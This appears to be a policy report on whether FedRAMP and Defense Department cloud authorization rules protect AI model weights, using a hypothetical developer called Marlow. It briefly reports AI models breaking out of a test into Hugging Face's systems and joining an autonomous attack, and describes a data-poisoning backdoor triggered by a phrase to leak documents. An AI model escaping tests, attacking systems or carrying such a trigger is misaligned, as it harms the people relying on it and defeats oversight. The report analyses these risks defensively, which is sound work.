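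An AI developer could easily end up in Microsoft's position. If a reviewer found that the developer of a model as widely used as Claude couldn't account for every copy of its weights, refusing certification would disrupt hundreds of public bodies.

### Who pays the assessors

Like every vendor in the program, Microsoft chose and paid the firms that assessed its product, GCC High. Two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get complete information about the product, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on concerns this way if they were unwilling to raise them with a client or put them in an official report. This gave the government information it might otherwise have missed, but it also meant that the official reports, which agencies rely on, could leave out the most important doubts.

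Kratos denies this account. The firm told ProPublica that it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and that Microsoft had submitted every required diagram. FedRAMP placed Kratos on a corrective plan, which can end in a loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with that decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

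GSA, which runs FedRAMP, argued that having vendors pay their assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. Companies pay their financial auditors in a similar way, and assessors have a reputation and an accreditation to lose. But a vendor can replace a difficult assessor, and losing a client as large as Microsoft would cost an assessor a lot of income.

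Microsoft replied in *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), a post by the vice president responsible for Office 365 engineering. Lorimer called the reporting flawed and said that GCC High had passed "a comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He said that repeated exchanges with reviewers were normal for a large cloud service, and that approval with a list of problems still to fix was standard practice. He didn't address the finding that the last team had worked through only two services.

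John Bergin, who handled the review for Microsoft, made a better argument when he told Dudley and Burke that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so the company could never tell what would satisfy it. He also said that if FedRAMP rejects answers from assessors it accredits, it should take that up with the assessors. This is a fair criticism of how the government divided the work, but the missing information was still important, and Bergin himself called the team's findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

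In a 2024 memorandum, the White House told FedRAMP to conduct rigorous reviews and to assess vendors' complex designs and encryption. GSA described a narrower role in 2026, telling ProPublica that the program's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies enough information to decide. Agencies often lack the staff to make that decision, according to Dudley and Burke, and few people remain at FedRAMP, so much of the checking is left to the vendor and the firm it pays.

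Criminal prosecution is another check. The Justice Department has charged a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture with misleading the government about a cloud platform's security, partly by hiding defects from assessors and telling colleagues to hide them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. The threat of such charges may discourage lying, but in the GCC High case the reviewers mainly complained that information was missing.

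### Whether 20x solves the problem

20x would remove some of the problems that arose with GCC High. It tells vendors in advance what evidence to supply, which addresses Bergin's complaint about the diagrams. Machine-read encryption settings are also harder to dispute than a paper about encryption strategy. Vendors can apply directly to FedRAMP without a sponsoring agency; GCC High's sponsor had already deployed the product and took Microsoft's side. OpenAI says it did not have to choose between speed and rigor, and Microsoft also supports the new method, though both companies benefit from faster approvals.

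The vendor still chooses much of what the assessor sees. It supplies the measurements, and Mondaq's *Time For A Change*, a legal summary, notes that vendors largely define and justify their own security methods. FedRAMP's rules recommend, but do not require, that vendors apply every indicator to every part of the service within the assessment scope. Under 20x, the vendor also still hires and pays the assessor.

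Automated tests also check only the systems that someone has connected to them, so they would miss a copy of the weights on Marlow's unlisted test server. They would also have done little to reveal Microsoft's engineers in China, unless someone had thought to test where support staff were located. An experienced assessor who interviews engineers and follows up odd answers might find both. Automation could give assessors more time for that work, but vendors could also use it to justify paying for less of it.

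The pressure to approve may also return. FedRAMP said in November that agencies across the government were already using services with pilot certifications earned before the stricter final rules. If one of these services fell short of the full requirements, FedRAMP would have the same difficulty it had with GCC High. The program wants to certify thousands of products, and each one its small staff has to review leaves less time for the others.

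20x is probably an improvement for catching routine weaknesses such as open network ports and unencrypted storage, which software can find quickly and reliably. For a complicated service whose vendor is reluctant to explain it, FedRAMP would still need expert reviewers with the authority to refuse certification.

### Faster repair of vulnerabilities

The 2026 rules are strictest on software vulnerabilities. On 10 June CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, ordered agencies to prioritize repairs by four factors: whether a flaw is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to use it, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it could do. FedRAMP (2026) responded by moving up its own rules for cloud vendors from June 2027 to 7 December 2026.

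Vendors must now look for flaws continually, and FedRAMP considers it insufficient to rely on monthly scans, as most Rev5 vendors did. They must assess whether an attacker could reach a flaw from the internet and exploit it, and assume the attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. If attackers are known to exploit a flaw, vendors must fix it by CISA's deadline unless they have a valid technical reason not to. For other flaws, they can first reduce the risk, for example by taking the affected system off the internet, and finish the repair later.

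This matters for weights because attackers often break into networks through unrepaired flaws in internet-facing servers, and a thief who gets in that way may be able to reach the copy of the model that the service runs. But the rules apply only to the certified service, and they can't help against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

Some vendors told FedRAMP that they lacked the people or the ability to fix exposed flaws so fast. In July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said of such vendors, "I don't want you in the FedRAMP marketplace," according to MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says*. He was speaking days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Doubleday's *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI* describes providers as still "scrambling"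 to adopt the rules in November.

A vendor that misses the December date can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will notify every agency. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification after that date. This is a much firmer threat than Microsoft faced over GCC High, but FedRAMP has not yet shown that it would carry it out against a service that many agencies use every day.

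## Defense impact levels and models on classified networks

The Defense Department accepts FedRAMP certification on its own only for its least sensitive information. For anything else, a cloud service also needs approval at one of the department's impact levels (ILs), the highest of which allows secret information. Copies of commercial models on classified networks are probably among the best guarded, so the rules for those networks are a good test of whether even strict conditions of sale protect a developer's other copies.

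### From IL2 to IL6

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the impact levels. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines them by how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if it leaked, changed or became unavailable. Only levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 exist, because DISA folded levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4 years ago, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported. The January 2025 edition may no longer be the newest, since Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a vendor's explainer, dates the current release to December 2025. That explainer still describes four levels, though DISA may have changed individual requirements.

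| Level | Information | Who can share the hardware | Provider's staff | Main connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public, or unclassified and needing little protection | Anyone | Any nationality | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Other customers, with strong virtual separation | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" | Private link to the department's unclassified network |
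| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Federal government users | As for IL4, with deeper background checks | As for IL4, and able to work without the internet |
| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | Federal government users, in a facility cleared for secrets | US citizens with clearances | The department's Secret network |

IL2 adds almost nothing to FedRAMP's Moderate level, which is now Class C. At IL4, most of the department's traffic passes through a checkpoint with a firewall and intrusion detection. The checkpoint is mainly meant to protect the department's network from the cloud provider. It doesn't protect the application in the cloud, so the provider has to defend the service and any weights inside it. According to DISA, the systems a provider uses to manage an IL4 or IL5 service may also connect to its corporate network, and through that to the internet.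 An intruder on the corporate network might therefore reach the weights, even though the department's staff use a private link.

The encryption rules have a similar emphasis. At every level, the department must be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that only it controls, which makes the data harder for the provider's employees to read. But DISA defines the department's data as what its users put into the service or create there. That doesn't include weights that a developer supplies, so this rule doesn't require anyone to encrypt them.

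### Who grants a provisional authorization

A provisional authorization is DISA's approval of a cloud service to host the department's information at a given level. Suppose Marlow wants its government cloud authorized at IL5. An office in the department must first sponsor the application. An independent assessor accredited under FedRAMP then tests the FedRAMP High controls and the department's additions together. DISA's assessors review the results and estimate the overall risk, and a DISA official decides whether to sign the authorization. Each office that uses the service still needs its own authorization to operate. For IL2, DISA skips most of this and accepts a FedRAMP certification at Moderate or High without issuing a written authorization.

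DISA's review gives the government another chance to find anything Marlow's paid assessor missed. DISA can also revoke an authorization if Marlow stops meeting the requirements, though it calls this "an extreme measure" and would first try to solve the problem with the company.

The authorization applies to one service, not to the company that sells it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is approved at IL2 in its ordinary US regions, at IL2, IL4 and IL5 in its GovCloud regions, and at IL6 in its Secret Region. The customer's settings can matter too. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, an office that wants to rely on Google's IL5 approval has to use a product called Assured Workloads and buy a higher tier of support.

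A developer can also sell through a cloud that already has approval. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic says select Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, are authorized for IL4 and IL5 work in GovCloud. A service built on an approved cloud inherits that cloud's controls, although DISA still has to assess the new application. The developer doesn't need to build an IL5 data center, and its model can reach a sensitive defense network while the developer changes little or nothing about its own network.

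A developer that sells at every level through AWS would need copies of its weights in at least two sets of data centers, one for GovCloud and one for the Secret Region. Each set may be well guarded, but it adds administrators and equipment that the developer has to trust.

### National security systems and "IL7"

FedRAMP doesn't cover classified information. Providers must follow the rules of the Committee on National Security Systems at IL6 and for some systems at IL5. An IL6 service must meet the FedRAMP High baseline, the committee's high baseline, extra controls for national security systems and an overlay for classified information.

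These rules isolate the service much more thoroughly. The provider must run it on dedicated hardware in a closed environment that also contains the systems that manage it. Staff log in with hardware tokens issued for the Secret network. In government data centers, the provider can't reuse storage devices for less sensitive work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency clears the provider's own facility and people, and it reviews the assessment jointly with DISA.

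IL6 also changes the usual order of a purchase from a new supplier. Defense acquisition rules normally require a provisional authorization before the department awards a cloud contract, unless its chief information officer grants a waiver or the service will run privately in government buildings. But a new supplier can't get its facility cleared for IL6 until it has a contract that calls for the clearance, so the department has to choose the supplier before knowing whether it can qualify. The department can still keep classified data off the service until the supplier qualifies, but by then it has made plans around that supplier and may find it harder to buy elsewhere.

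DISA's impact levels stop at Secret. DISA leaves missions above Secret to other policies and notes that the intelligence agencies offer cloud services for them. But in May 2026 the department announced that eight companies would deploy AI in its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, which presumably means Top Secret networks. A vendor with "IL7" approval may well have passed a demanding review, but DISA's guide doesn't list the controls it had to meet.

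The technical terms of the May agreements are mostly unknown. The companies will provide resources to field their products at both levels, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Breaking Defense reported that some companies already had contracts on the day of the announcement while others were still settling details, and that the department didn't say when the models would be available. The article doesn't cover who will hold the model weights.

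### How the weights get there

The network's rules still determine much of what has to happen. Suppose Marlow agrees to supply a model to a cloud company's Secret region.

Marlow starts by copying the weights on its research cluster and packaging the copy for delivery. At this point Marlow holds the weights, and its own policies protect them. DISA's requirements don't yet apply to the copy because they cover the service offered to the department, and a file on the research cluster isn't yet part of that service. If an intruder already controls the cluster, the security of the Secret region can't protect the weights there.

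The copy then has to enter a closed environment. Marlow can't upload it over the internet, so someone would have to send it through an approved transfer system or carry it in on disks. Marlow, a courier or the cloud company may have custody along the way. DISA requires encryption for customer data that crosses a network, but Marlow's weights aren't the customer's data. The contract between Marlow and the cloud company would have to specify whether the disks are encrypted and who receives the key.

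Once the weights are inside, the cloud company's cleared staff load them onto its hardware and run the model. IL6's rules on buildings, staff and networks now protect this copy, like everything else in the region. Marlow can't keep the only decryption key at its headquarters, because headquarters has no connection to the region where the model runs. Somebody inside the region must therefore be able to unlock the weights.

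What the department buys determines who else could copy the weights. If it buys a finished service, its staff manage little more than user accounts and can query the model without access to the weights. If it rents computing capacity and installs the model on virtual machines it controls, its own administrators could copy the weights. Another contractor may also be involved. Breaking Defense reports that when the department made its May agreements, Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit from Palantir, a defense software company. In such cases the developer has to rely on its contracts with the companies between it and the department.

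To update the model, Marlow trains a new version, packages it and sends it in through the same steps. The old version stays on the region's hardware until someone erases it. The cloud company must give the department 30 days' notice of any significant change, meaning one likely to affect the system's security, and DISA can revoke the authorization if the company makes a risky change without approval. It isn't clear whether a new version of a model would count as a significant change. An office that always wants the latest model will need frequent deliveries, and for each one Marlow must prepare another portable copy of its most valuable file.

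When an office stops using a cloud service, the cloud company must return the department's data and then make its own copies irretrievable. DISA's rules for this stage include no similar duty to return or erase a developer's weights, so Marlow would need to negotiate one. A developer might want that protection because the military kept using Claude after talks in Anthropic's dispute with the department collapsed.

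### The isolated copy and the original

The copy in the Secret region would be very hard to steal over a network. A criminal gang with an administrator's stolen password would still need a hardware token and a way into the closed environment. A foreign intelligence service would probably have to recruit a cleared employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or get into the building. Leading states can do all of these things, but each is slower and riskier than a remote break-in. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map IL6 to their draft standard for SL5, the top of RAND's scale, so they evidently consider IL6 a useful place to start.

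Emil Michael said that the department had signed up open-source suppliers as well as proprietary ones. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, so isolating it protects only the military's prompts and the model's outputs.

The rules for classified networks do most to protect a model that the Defense Department has trained further on secret material. The new weights could reveal some of that material and would presumably be classified themselves. If a copy of them turned up on Marlow's research cluster, DISA would treat it as a data spill, an incident that the department and the cloud company must report and respond to immediately. The theft of the original weights from the same cluster would not be a data spill, because they contain no government secrets.

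The department also has the least control over the original copy of the model. In its rules for managing unclassified cloud services, DISA concedes that the department "cannot dictate how a CSP [cloud service provider] architects its commercial service offerings" unless they are dedicated to the department. If that is true of a commercial service running beside the government's, it is hard to see how DISA could claim authority over a training cluster that serves no customers.

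A somewhat wider reading is possible. DISA divides the authorization boundary into the service and the provider's organization, including its corporate network, buildings and security policies, because a service inherits weaknesses from the company that runs it. If Marlow ran the IL5 service itself and its researchers used the same login system as the service's administrators, an assessor would have good reason to examine that system. But if a cloud company hosts the model, the cloud company is the provider. At IL6, the provider's top managers also need clearances, which give the government some information about who controls the company but don't make its servers more secure.

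The department could write a separate condition for the original copy, though it couldn't sensibly demand IL6 there. If a third of Marlow's researchers were foreign citizens, the citizenship rule alone would remove them from the project. Researchers who download data and software every day would also struggle to work in a closed environment. Limiting who can copy the weights and requiring Marlow to report thefts would disrupt the work much less. If an intruder altered a model before delivery, cleared staff could carry the altered version into a classified network, so the department has its own reason to ask for these measures.

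Breaking Defense mentions no such condition in the May agreements, and DISA's requirements on separation, encryption, staff and networks don't mention model weights. The closest thing to an exception is a proposed Senate bill that would require large AI contractors to report who has access to their weights. As Vincent describes it, they would also have to tell the department about a theft within 72 hours of discovering it. These duties would apply to the developer wherever it keeps its models. But the bill's security guidance is voluntary, so a developer with poor security could comply by reporting it accurately.

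## Which of a developer's systems an authorization covers

FedRAMP and DISA approve a service, not the company that sells it, so someone has to decide which of the company's computers, staff and procedures belong to the service. A purchase requirement directly protects the weights on Marlow's research cluster only if the cluster is counted as part of the service.

### The boundary in federal policy

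Circular A-130, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines the authorization boundary as all components of the information system that an official is authorizing, except connected systems that have their own authorization. This definition doesn't settle which components belong to a system, and a footnote gives agencies "significant flexibility" to decide that.

The flexibility is limited because the circular defines a federal information system in much the same way as FISMA does, and that definition would rarely include a cluster where Marlow trains models for its own business.

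OMB's definition of an authorization to operate might also allow an official to consider the security of the research cluster. The official who signs an authorization accepts the risk to the agency, other organizations and "the Nation". An official who thought the theft of Marlow's model would harm the country could take that into account. But the official is accepting the risk of operating the system, and the research cluster is equally exposed whether or not the department uses Marlow's chatbot. The sale adds only the risk that someone steals the extra copy in the government cloud.

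FedRAMP sets its own scope for its assessments, which it now calls the Minimum Assessment Scope. In an April draft, FedRAMP (2025) argued that the term "authorization boundary" caused confusion in this context because an agency's boundary always includes some of the agency's own resources. An agency can examine more than FedRAMP does if it has the staff.

### FedRAMP's current rule

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to submit for assessment everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the data, integrity means that nobody improperly changes it, and availability means that its users can get it when they need it.

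How much this covers depends on a few definitions, which FedRAMP (2026) published with the rules:

- **Federal customer data** is whatever an agency and its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. It doesn't include account information or the usage records that the provider generates.
- To **handle** data is to do anything at all with it, from storing it to deleting it.
- **Likely** means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context".
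- The **information resources** that a provider has to consider include staff, policies and code as well as machines.

The rule can therefore cover almost any part of a company, but only to protect federal customer data. Weights that Marlow brings to the service are not federal customer data, because the department didn't supply them.

The rule has applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026. It becomes mandatory for Rev5 on 1 January 2027, though already certified services can wait until their first independent assessment after that date. Rev5 vendors have been able to switch since January 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025). Anthropic's Claude for Government, which presumably has a Rev5 certification, may still be using an older boundary.

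### From "directly" to "likely"

FedRAMP took years to settle on this rule. Sheppard Mullin's *FedRAMP Releases New Draft Authorization Boundary Guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes two earlier drafts that FedRAMP never finalized. The drafts divided data about the government's use of a service into several categories, and the industry could not agree on how much protection each needed.

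In its simpler draft of January 2025, FedRAMP proposed to include any service that handles federal information or "directly" affects its security. The draft specifically included login systems, management tools and encryption keys. Under the draft, a provider could leave out systems such as corporate email, customer service systems and development environments if a breach there was unlikely to affect the government's information directly.

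A training cluster is a kind of development environment. Engineers use it to build the next version of the product, and customers never use it. Under the January draft, Marlow could have pointed to this example and left the cluster out of the authorization with little argument.

In April, FedRAMP removed the examples and changed the test from direct effects to likely ones. The first final version, which FedRAMP (2025) applied to 20x from 30 May, replaced all earlier boundary guidance. The new wording makes it somewhat easier to argue that an authorization should cover training. If an intruder tampers with a model during training, this affects the government's data only after several more steps, so the effect is indirect, but it could still be likely.

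The missing examples are weak evidence that FedRAMP had changed its mind about development environments, though. It cut the draft from about six pages to two because of restrictions on how much policy agencies could issue, and it planned to publish advice on applying the rule separately. Nothing else in the April draft suggests a change.

### Who decides the scope

The provider decides what belongs to its service and documents the result in its certification package. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud services, calls this "handing scoping authority" to the provider. It advises vendors that they don't need to include an outside service that doesn't touch federal data and couldn't affect it.

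FedRAMP has a good reason for wanting a narrow scope. It argued in the January draft that effort spent on systems that pose almost no risk to the government's information leaves less for systems that pose more. An assessor who spends a week on Marlow's email has a week less for the servers that hold the department's files. But Marlow also saves money whenever it leaves something out, and the assessor who might object works for Marlow.

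The provider can't set the scope however it likes, because the test is mandatory and FedRAMP reviews the package. Agencies can also see which systems OpenAI included before they buy, because the company makes its Minimum Assessment Scope available to them through its Trust Portal.

Marlow may also add a supplement to its package that describes systems outside the scope. It could use this to tell the department how it guards its research cluster. However, FedRAMP wouldn't certify anything in the supplement, and Marlow would have to keep it clearly separate from the rest of the package.

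### The rule applied to Marlow

Suppose Marlow runs its own government service on separate servers. Its release pipeline is the software that tests, packages and installs new versions of the model. The table applies FedRAMP's test to seven parts of the company.

| Part of Marlow | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government servers that run the model | In | They process the department's prompts and files. |
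| Weight store that feeds these servers | In | Anyone who altered the weights could change how the service treats the department's data. |
| Release pipeline | In | It can replace the software and weights on the government servers. |
| Commercial API cluster | Out | It serves other customers and has no access to the department's data. |
| Training cluster | Arguable | It holds none of the department's data, but tampering there could reach the government service with the next release. |
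| Researchers' laptops | Out | The researchers can't log in to the government service or change it. |
| Unreleased model | Out | The government service doesn't use it. |

Some of these answers depend on how Marlow has arranged its systems. The authorization covers the release pipeline because the pipeline can change the running service. Under FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), a provider should log such changes and, where reasonable, install a fresh version instead of editing the live one. But Marlow could set the authorization boundary at the point where a finished model enters the government cloud. It would then treat the systems before that point as the source of a file that it inspects on arrival.

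The authorization would also cover the commercial cluster if that cluster served the department. Developers can avoid this by building a separate government version. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* lists FedRAMP editions of ChatGPT and the API as separate products, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* tells government customers to send all API requests to a special address, though this doesn't necessarily mean the hardware is separate. The government address offers all the flagship GPT models that commercial customers can use, so a thief who wanted one of them would have little reason to prefer the government's copy to the commercial one.

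Marlow's researchers may log in from their laptops every day to the cluster where the weights are, but the laptops are out of scope because the researchers don't keep the service running. FedRAMP's January draft gives the example of laptops belonging to engineers who do keep a service running, which a provider may have to wipe before disposal. If one of Marlow's researchers also did that job, her laptop would be in scope.

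The unreleased model may be the most valuable thing Marlow owns. Once Marlow adds it to the government service, the authorization covers the copy there but not the original. FedRAMP requires an in-depth assessment for a "transformative" change, one that brings substantial new security risks, and a lighter check for an "adaptive" one. Its definitions don't mention new models. If FedRAMP treated a major new model as transformative, an assessor would have an opportunity to ask how Marlow trained and stored it. A security incident in a developer's test environment does not necessarily delay adding a model to the government service. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models entered its certified government service weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous attack.

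### Theft and tampering

A thief can copy the weights from the training cluster without reading or changing any of the department's documents. Under FedRAMP's rule, the risk of theft is therefore no reason to include that cluster in the authorization, however valuable the weights are.

The duty to report incidents has the same gap. FedRAMP requires providers to report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. A thief who copied the weights from inside the government cloud could probably also have read the department's prompts, so Marlow would probably have to report the break-in. If the thief took the same weights from the research cluster, this rule wouldn't require Marlow to tell anyone.

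Tampering can harm the department's data. An intruder on the research cluster could add training examples that teach the model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase. If the model can open files and send messages, that phrase could make it send the department's documents to a stranger or change the figures in a budget. Marlow's pipeline would deliver the altered model like any other. A check that the file hadn't changed in transit would pass, because the tampering happened before delivery.

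This argument is weaker for a simple chatbot. Its bad answers may mislead the department's staff, but they don't change the files staff uploaded, and FedRAMP's definition of customer data concerns what users supply. The argument is much stronger for models that act on a user's behalf, and OpenAI's desktop app for government already includes automations and the coding tool Codex.

Theft of the weights could also lead to an attack on the department's data. A thief could experiment on the stolen copy in private until he found a prompt that made the model ignore its instructions, then try it on the government service. But he would still have to get the prompt to the department's model and past its other defenses, so a provider could fairly easily say that such an attack isn't "likely".

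The training cluster may therefore be in scope because of the risk to integrity, but never because of the risk of theft. The two problems call for partly different safeguards. Suppose that 300 researchers can read the weights on Marlow's cluster and 10 engineers can approve a release. To prevent tampering, Marlow could require two of the ten to approve every version, control who adds training data, and record a digital fingerprint of the finished file. All 300 researchers could still copy the weights. An assessor checking the cluster for signs of tampering would probably also ask for strong logins and access logs, which make theft harder too. But the rule would give the assessor no reason to limit who can read the weights or how much data can leave the building.

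### The case for including the training cluster

An assessor could reasonably argue for including the training cluster. FedRAMP's definition of a resource covers the code, staff and procedures behind a service as well as the machines that run it. The model does most of the processing of the department's data, and its behavior comes from training. Testing the finished model may not reveal a hidden instruction, so it can't fully make up for a compromised cluster. FedRAMP also dropped the word "directly", which was the main obstacle to this argument in the January draft.

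Marlow could reply that this argument would cover too much. Intruders could also tamper with the chips it buys, the free software it uses and the tools that compile its code. If the service included every distant source of possible harm, Marlow would have to submit a large number of other companies' products for assessment, which is the kind of excess FedRAMP wrote the rule to prevent.

The word "likely" is also ambiguous, because FedRAMP doesn't explain whether a system is in scope when its normal operation is likely to affect customer data or when a break-in would be. The second reading is more sensible for a security rule, and the January draft used it when it referred to the effects of a loss of security. But even on that reading, a training cluster might be out of scope, because most intruders would want to copy a model or use the computers for their own purposes, and few would have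 the skill to plant a hidden instruction that survived Marlow's tests.

Timing also limits the argument. Once Marlow has delivered a model, an intruder on the research cluster can't change the version the department uses, only the next one. Marlow could concede that the machines training the next government model are in scope during training, and still leave out the storage where it keeps older models and experiments, even though a thief might find what he wanted there.

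A provider can probably leave its training cluster out under the present rule, as long as it checks new models carefully before they enter the government service. A cautious assessor should at least ask how the provider knows that nobody tampered with those models. FedRAMP could settle the matter with very little effort by publishing an example about AI training. If it included training, it would also have to say whether it wanted protection from theft, since its present test is about the customer's data.

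### A model in another company's cloud

A developer that sells only through an approved cloud can avoid the question entirely. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon operates one deployment account for each developer in each region where Bedrock is available. After a developer delivers its model, Amazon copies the software for running and training it, presumably along with the weights, into that developer's accounts. The developer has no access to the accounts, so it can't see customers' prompts or the model's answers.

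This is good for the department's privacy. It also partly protects the copies in Amazon's accounts, because an attacker who bribed one of Marlow's engineers still couldn't reach them. But it means Marlow handles no federal customer data, so if it sold to the government only through Bedrock, it would probably need no certification of its own. In that case, no assessor would look at its offices, its staff or its research cluster.

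Amazon would still have to consider what Marlow's model could do to the department's data. When an outside resource could affect that data, the provider must document how and why it uses the resource and what it has done to reduce the risk. FedRAMP's stricter April 2025 draft would have brought every relevant part of an outside service into scope if the service had no certification. Under the present rule, a cloud company could write that it scans incoming models and keeps them from reaching the internet. These precautions help guard against a tampered model, but they don't protect the copy on Marlow's cluster.

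Marlow could also deliver the model for the department to install on its own machines. FedRAMP doesn't cover software that an agency installs and runs this way, so the department itself would have to authorize the system. The security of that copy of the weights would then depend on how well the department runs those machines.

### Fine-tuning on government data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the department gives Marlow 50,000 old case files so that the model learns to draft letters in the department's style. The files are federal customer data, so any computer that trains the model on them is in scope. The new weights could reveal some of what is in the files, as with a model trained further on secret material, so Marlow would find it hard to argue that the place where it stores the weights is out of scope.

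In this case, FedRAMP's rule does protect weights from theft. How much this helps Marlow's other models depends on where Marlow tunes this one. If it uses its research cluster, at least that part of the cluster comes into scope, and so do the staff who manage it. Marlow can avoid this by copying the original model into the government cloud and tuning it there, which would usually be cheaper than getting a research cluster certified. It would then have one more well-guarded copy, but its research cluster would be unchanged. Amazon also keeps tuned models separate by giving each customer who tunes a model on Bedrock a private copy, according to AWS's *Security, privacy, and responsible AI*.

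In October 2025, FedRAMP replaced the term "federal information" with "federal customer data", which may have narrowed this protection, although FedRAMP said that the change wasn't substantive. OMB's definition of federal information includes anything created "for" the government, in any form. That could include a model that Marlow tuned for the department using only Marlow's own examples. The weights of such a model aren't federal customer data, because the model contains nothing that the department supplied. The department could still protect them through its contract, since FedRAMP notes that an agency may require more than the rules do.

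In theory, an agency could bring a whole training cluster into scope under the rule by letting the developer train its general models on government files, because every copy of those models might then contain federal customer data. But this would put the agency's information at risk to protect the developer's weights, and no sensible official would agree to it. OpenAI says it doesn't train models on customer data from its government products.

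### The least protected copy

Invented figures can illustrate RAND's warning that a thief needs only one copy. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that the copy on Marlow's commercial cluster is stolen, and a 10 percent chance for the one on its research cluster. For the government copy, certification reduces the chance from 5 percent under ordinary protection to 1 percent. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all three copies stay safe that year is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84.6 percent, which leaves a 15.4 percent chance that someone steals the model.

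| Situation | Government copy | Commercial copy | Research copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale to the government | None | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Government copy without certification | 5% | 5% | 10% | 18.8% |
| Government copy with certification | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15.4% |
| No certification, safer research cluster | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Certification and safer research cluster | 1% | 5% | 5% | 10.7% |

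Certification removes most of the risk that the government copy adds, but Marlow's weights are still slightly less safe than before the sale. Even a government copy that nobody could steal would only bring the risk back to 14.5 percent. Marlow would do a little better by halving the risk at its research cluster and leaving the government copy with ordinary protection.

Real thefts aren't independent. If one stolen password opened both the commercial and the research clusters, the total risk would be lower than the table shows, because the two losses would tend to happen together. A patient attacker who studied all three copies and attacked only the easiest would choose the research cluster every time, so the better protection that certification gives the government copy would make no difference.

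The result also depends on the government copy being reasonably safe even without certification. If Marlow had planned to install the model on a neglected server in a regional office, with a 30 percent chance of theft each year, certification would have removed the largest risk. A developer that runs a professional commercial service is less likely to plan such an installation, though a small one selling its first government product might.

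If Marlow hasn't released a model and the only copy is on the research cluster, the risk is 10 percent, with or without a certified government cloud.

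## Whether accreditation improves security in the rest of the company

Certification could still make Marlow's research cluster safer without covering it. Spillover is the security that a company's other systems gain from a requirement that doesn't apply to them. Even a small spillover would matter in the example of Marlow's three copies. Adding a certified government copy raised the yearly risk of theft from 14.5 to 15.4 percent. The certification work would cancel that increase if it also cut the risk at the research cluster from 10 percent to about 9.1 percent.

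### Shared systems and staff

If Marlow has to give hardware keys to the engineers who run its government service, it may find it simpler to give them to all employees. A thief with a researcher's stolen password would then have much more trouble reaching the research cluster. This depends on researchers using the same login system under the same rules as those engineers, and Marlow could easily require keys only from the engineers.

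Shared logging is harder to extend. Marlow could send records from the research cluster to the monitoring system it built for the government cloud, but someone would have to work out what a theft would look like there. Researchers move huge files every day, so an alarm designed for a quiet government service would go off so often that someone would disable it. A shared release pipeline mainly helps against tampering. It would reduce theft only if Marlow also removed researchers' direct access to model files, so that they could test a model without being able to copy it.

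Staff may also carry good habits from one part of the company to another. An engineer who has spent a year listing every server in the government cloud might ask why nobody has such a list for research, and might find the unlisted test server with a copy of the weights on it. But the certification doesn't give her the authority she would need to remove that copy, and Marlow's research managers would have to accept some delay to their work.

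A developer that rents its training cluster may benefit from the cloud company's accreditation. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that supply its computing power. Amazon's ordinary US regions have IL2 approval, so if Marlow trained its models there, assessors would already have examined the underlying cloud service, but not whom Marlow allows onto the machines it rents. A purpose-built training site might also be outside the approved regions.

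Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that governments require the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from to adopt two practices: a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and a secure framework for developing models. Since many frontier developers rent computing power from US cloud companies, Anthropic expected an effect "similar to broad market regulation". This would be more direct than ordinary spillover because the government would choose the practices with AI models in mind.

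### One service or two

Federal policy relies on security improvements reaching other customers through the product itself. FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section II. Vision*, part of the White House's 2024 memorandum, says the program should not push cloud companies into building separate federal products. The White House expects the companies to put what they learn from FedRAMP into "their core services, benefiting all customers". In a May draft of its rules for agencies, FedRAMP (2026) also advised agencies to encourage commercial services "without incentivizing government-specific services".

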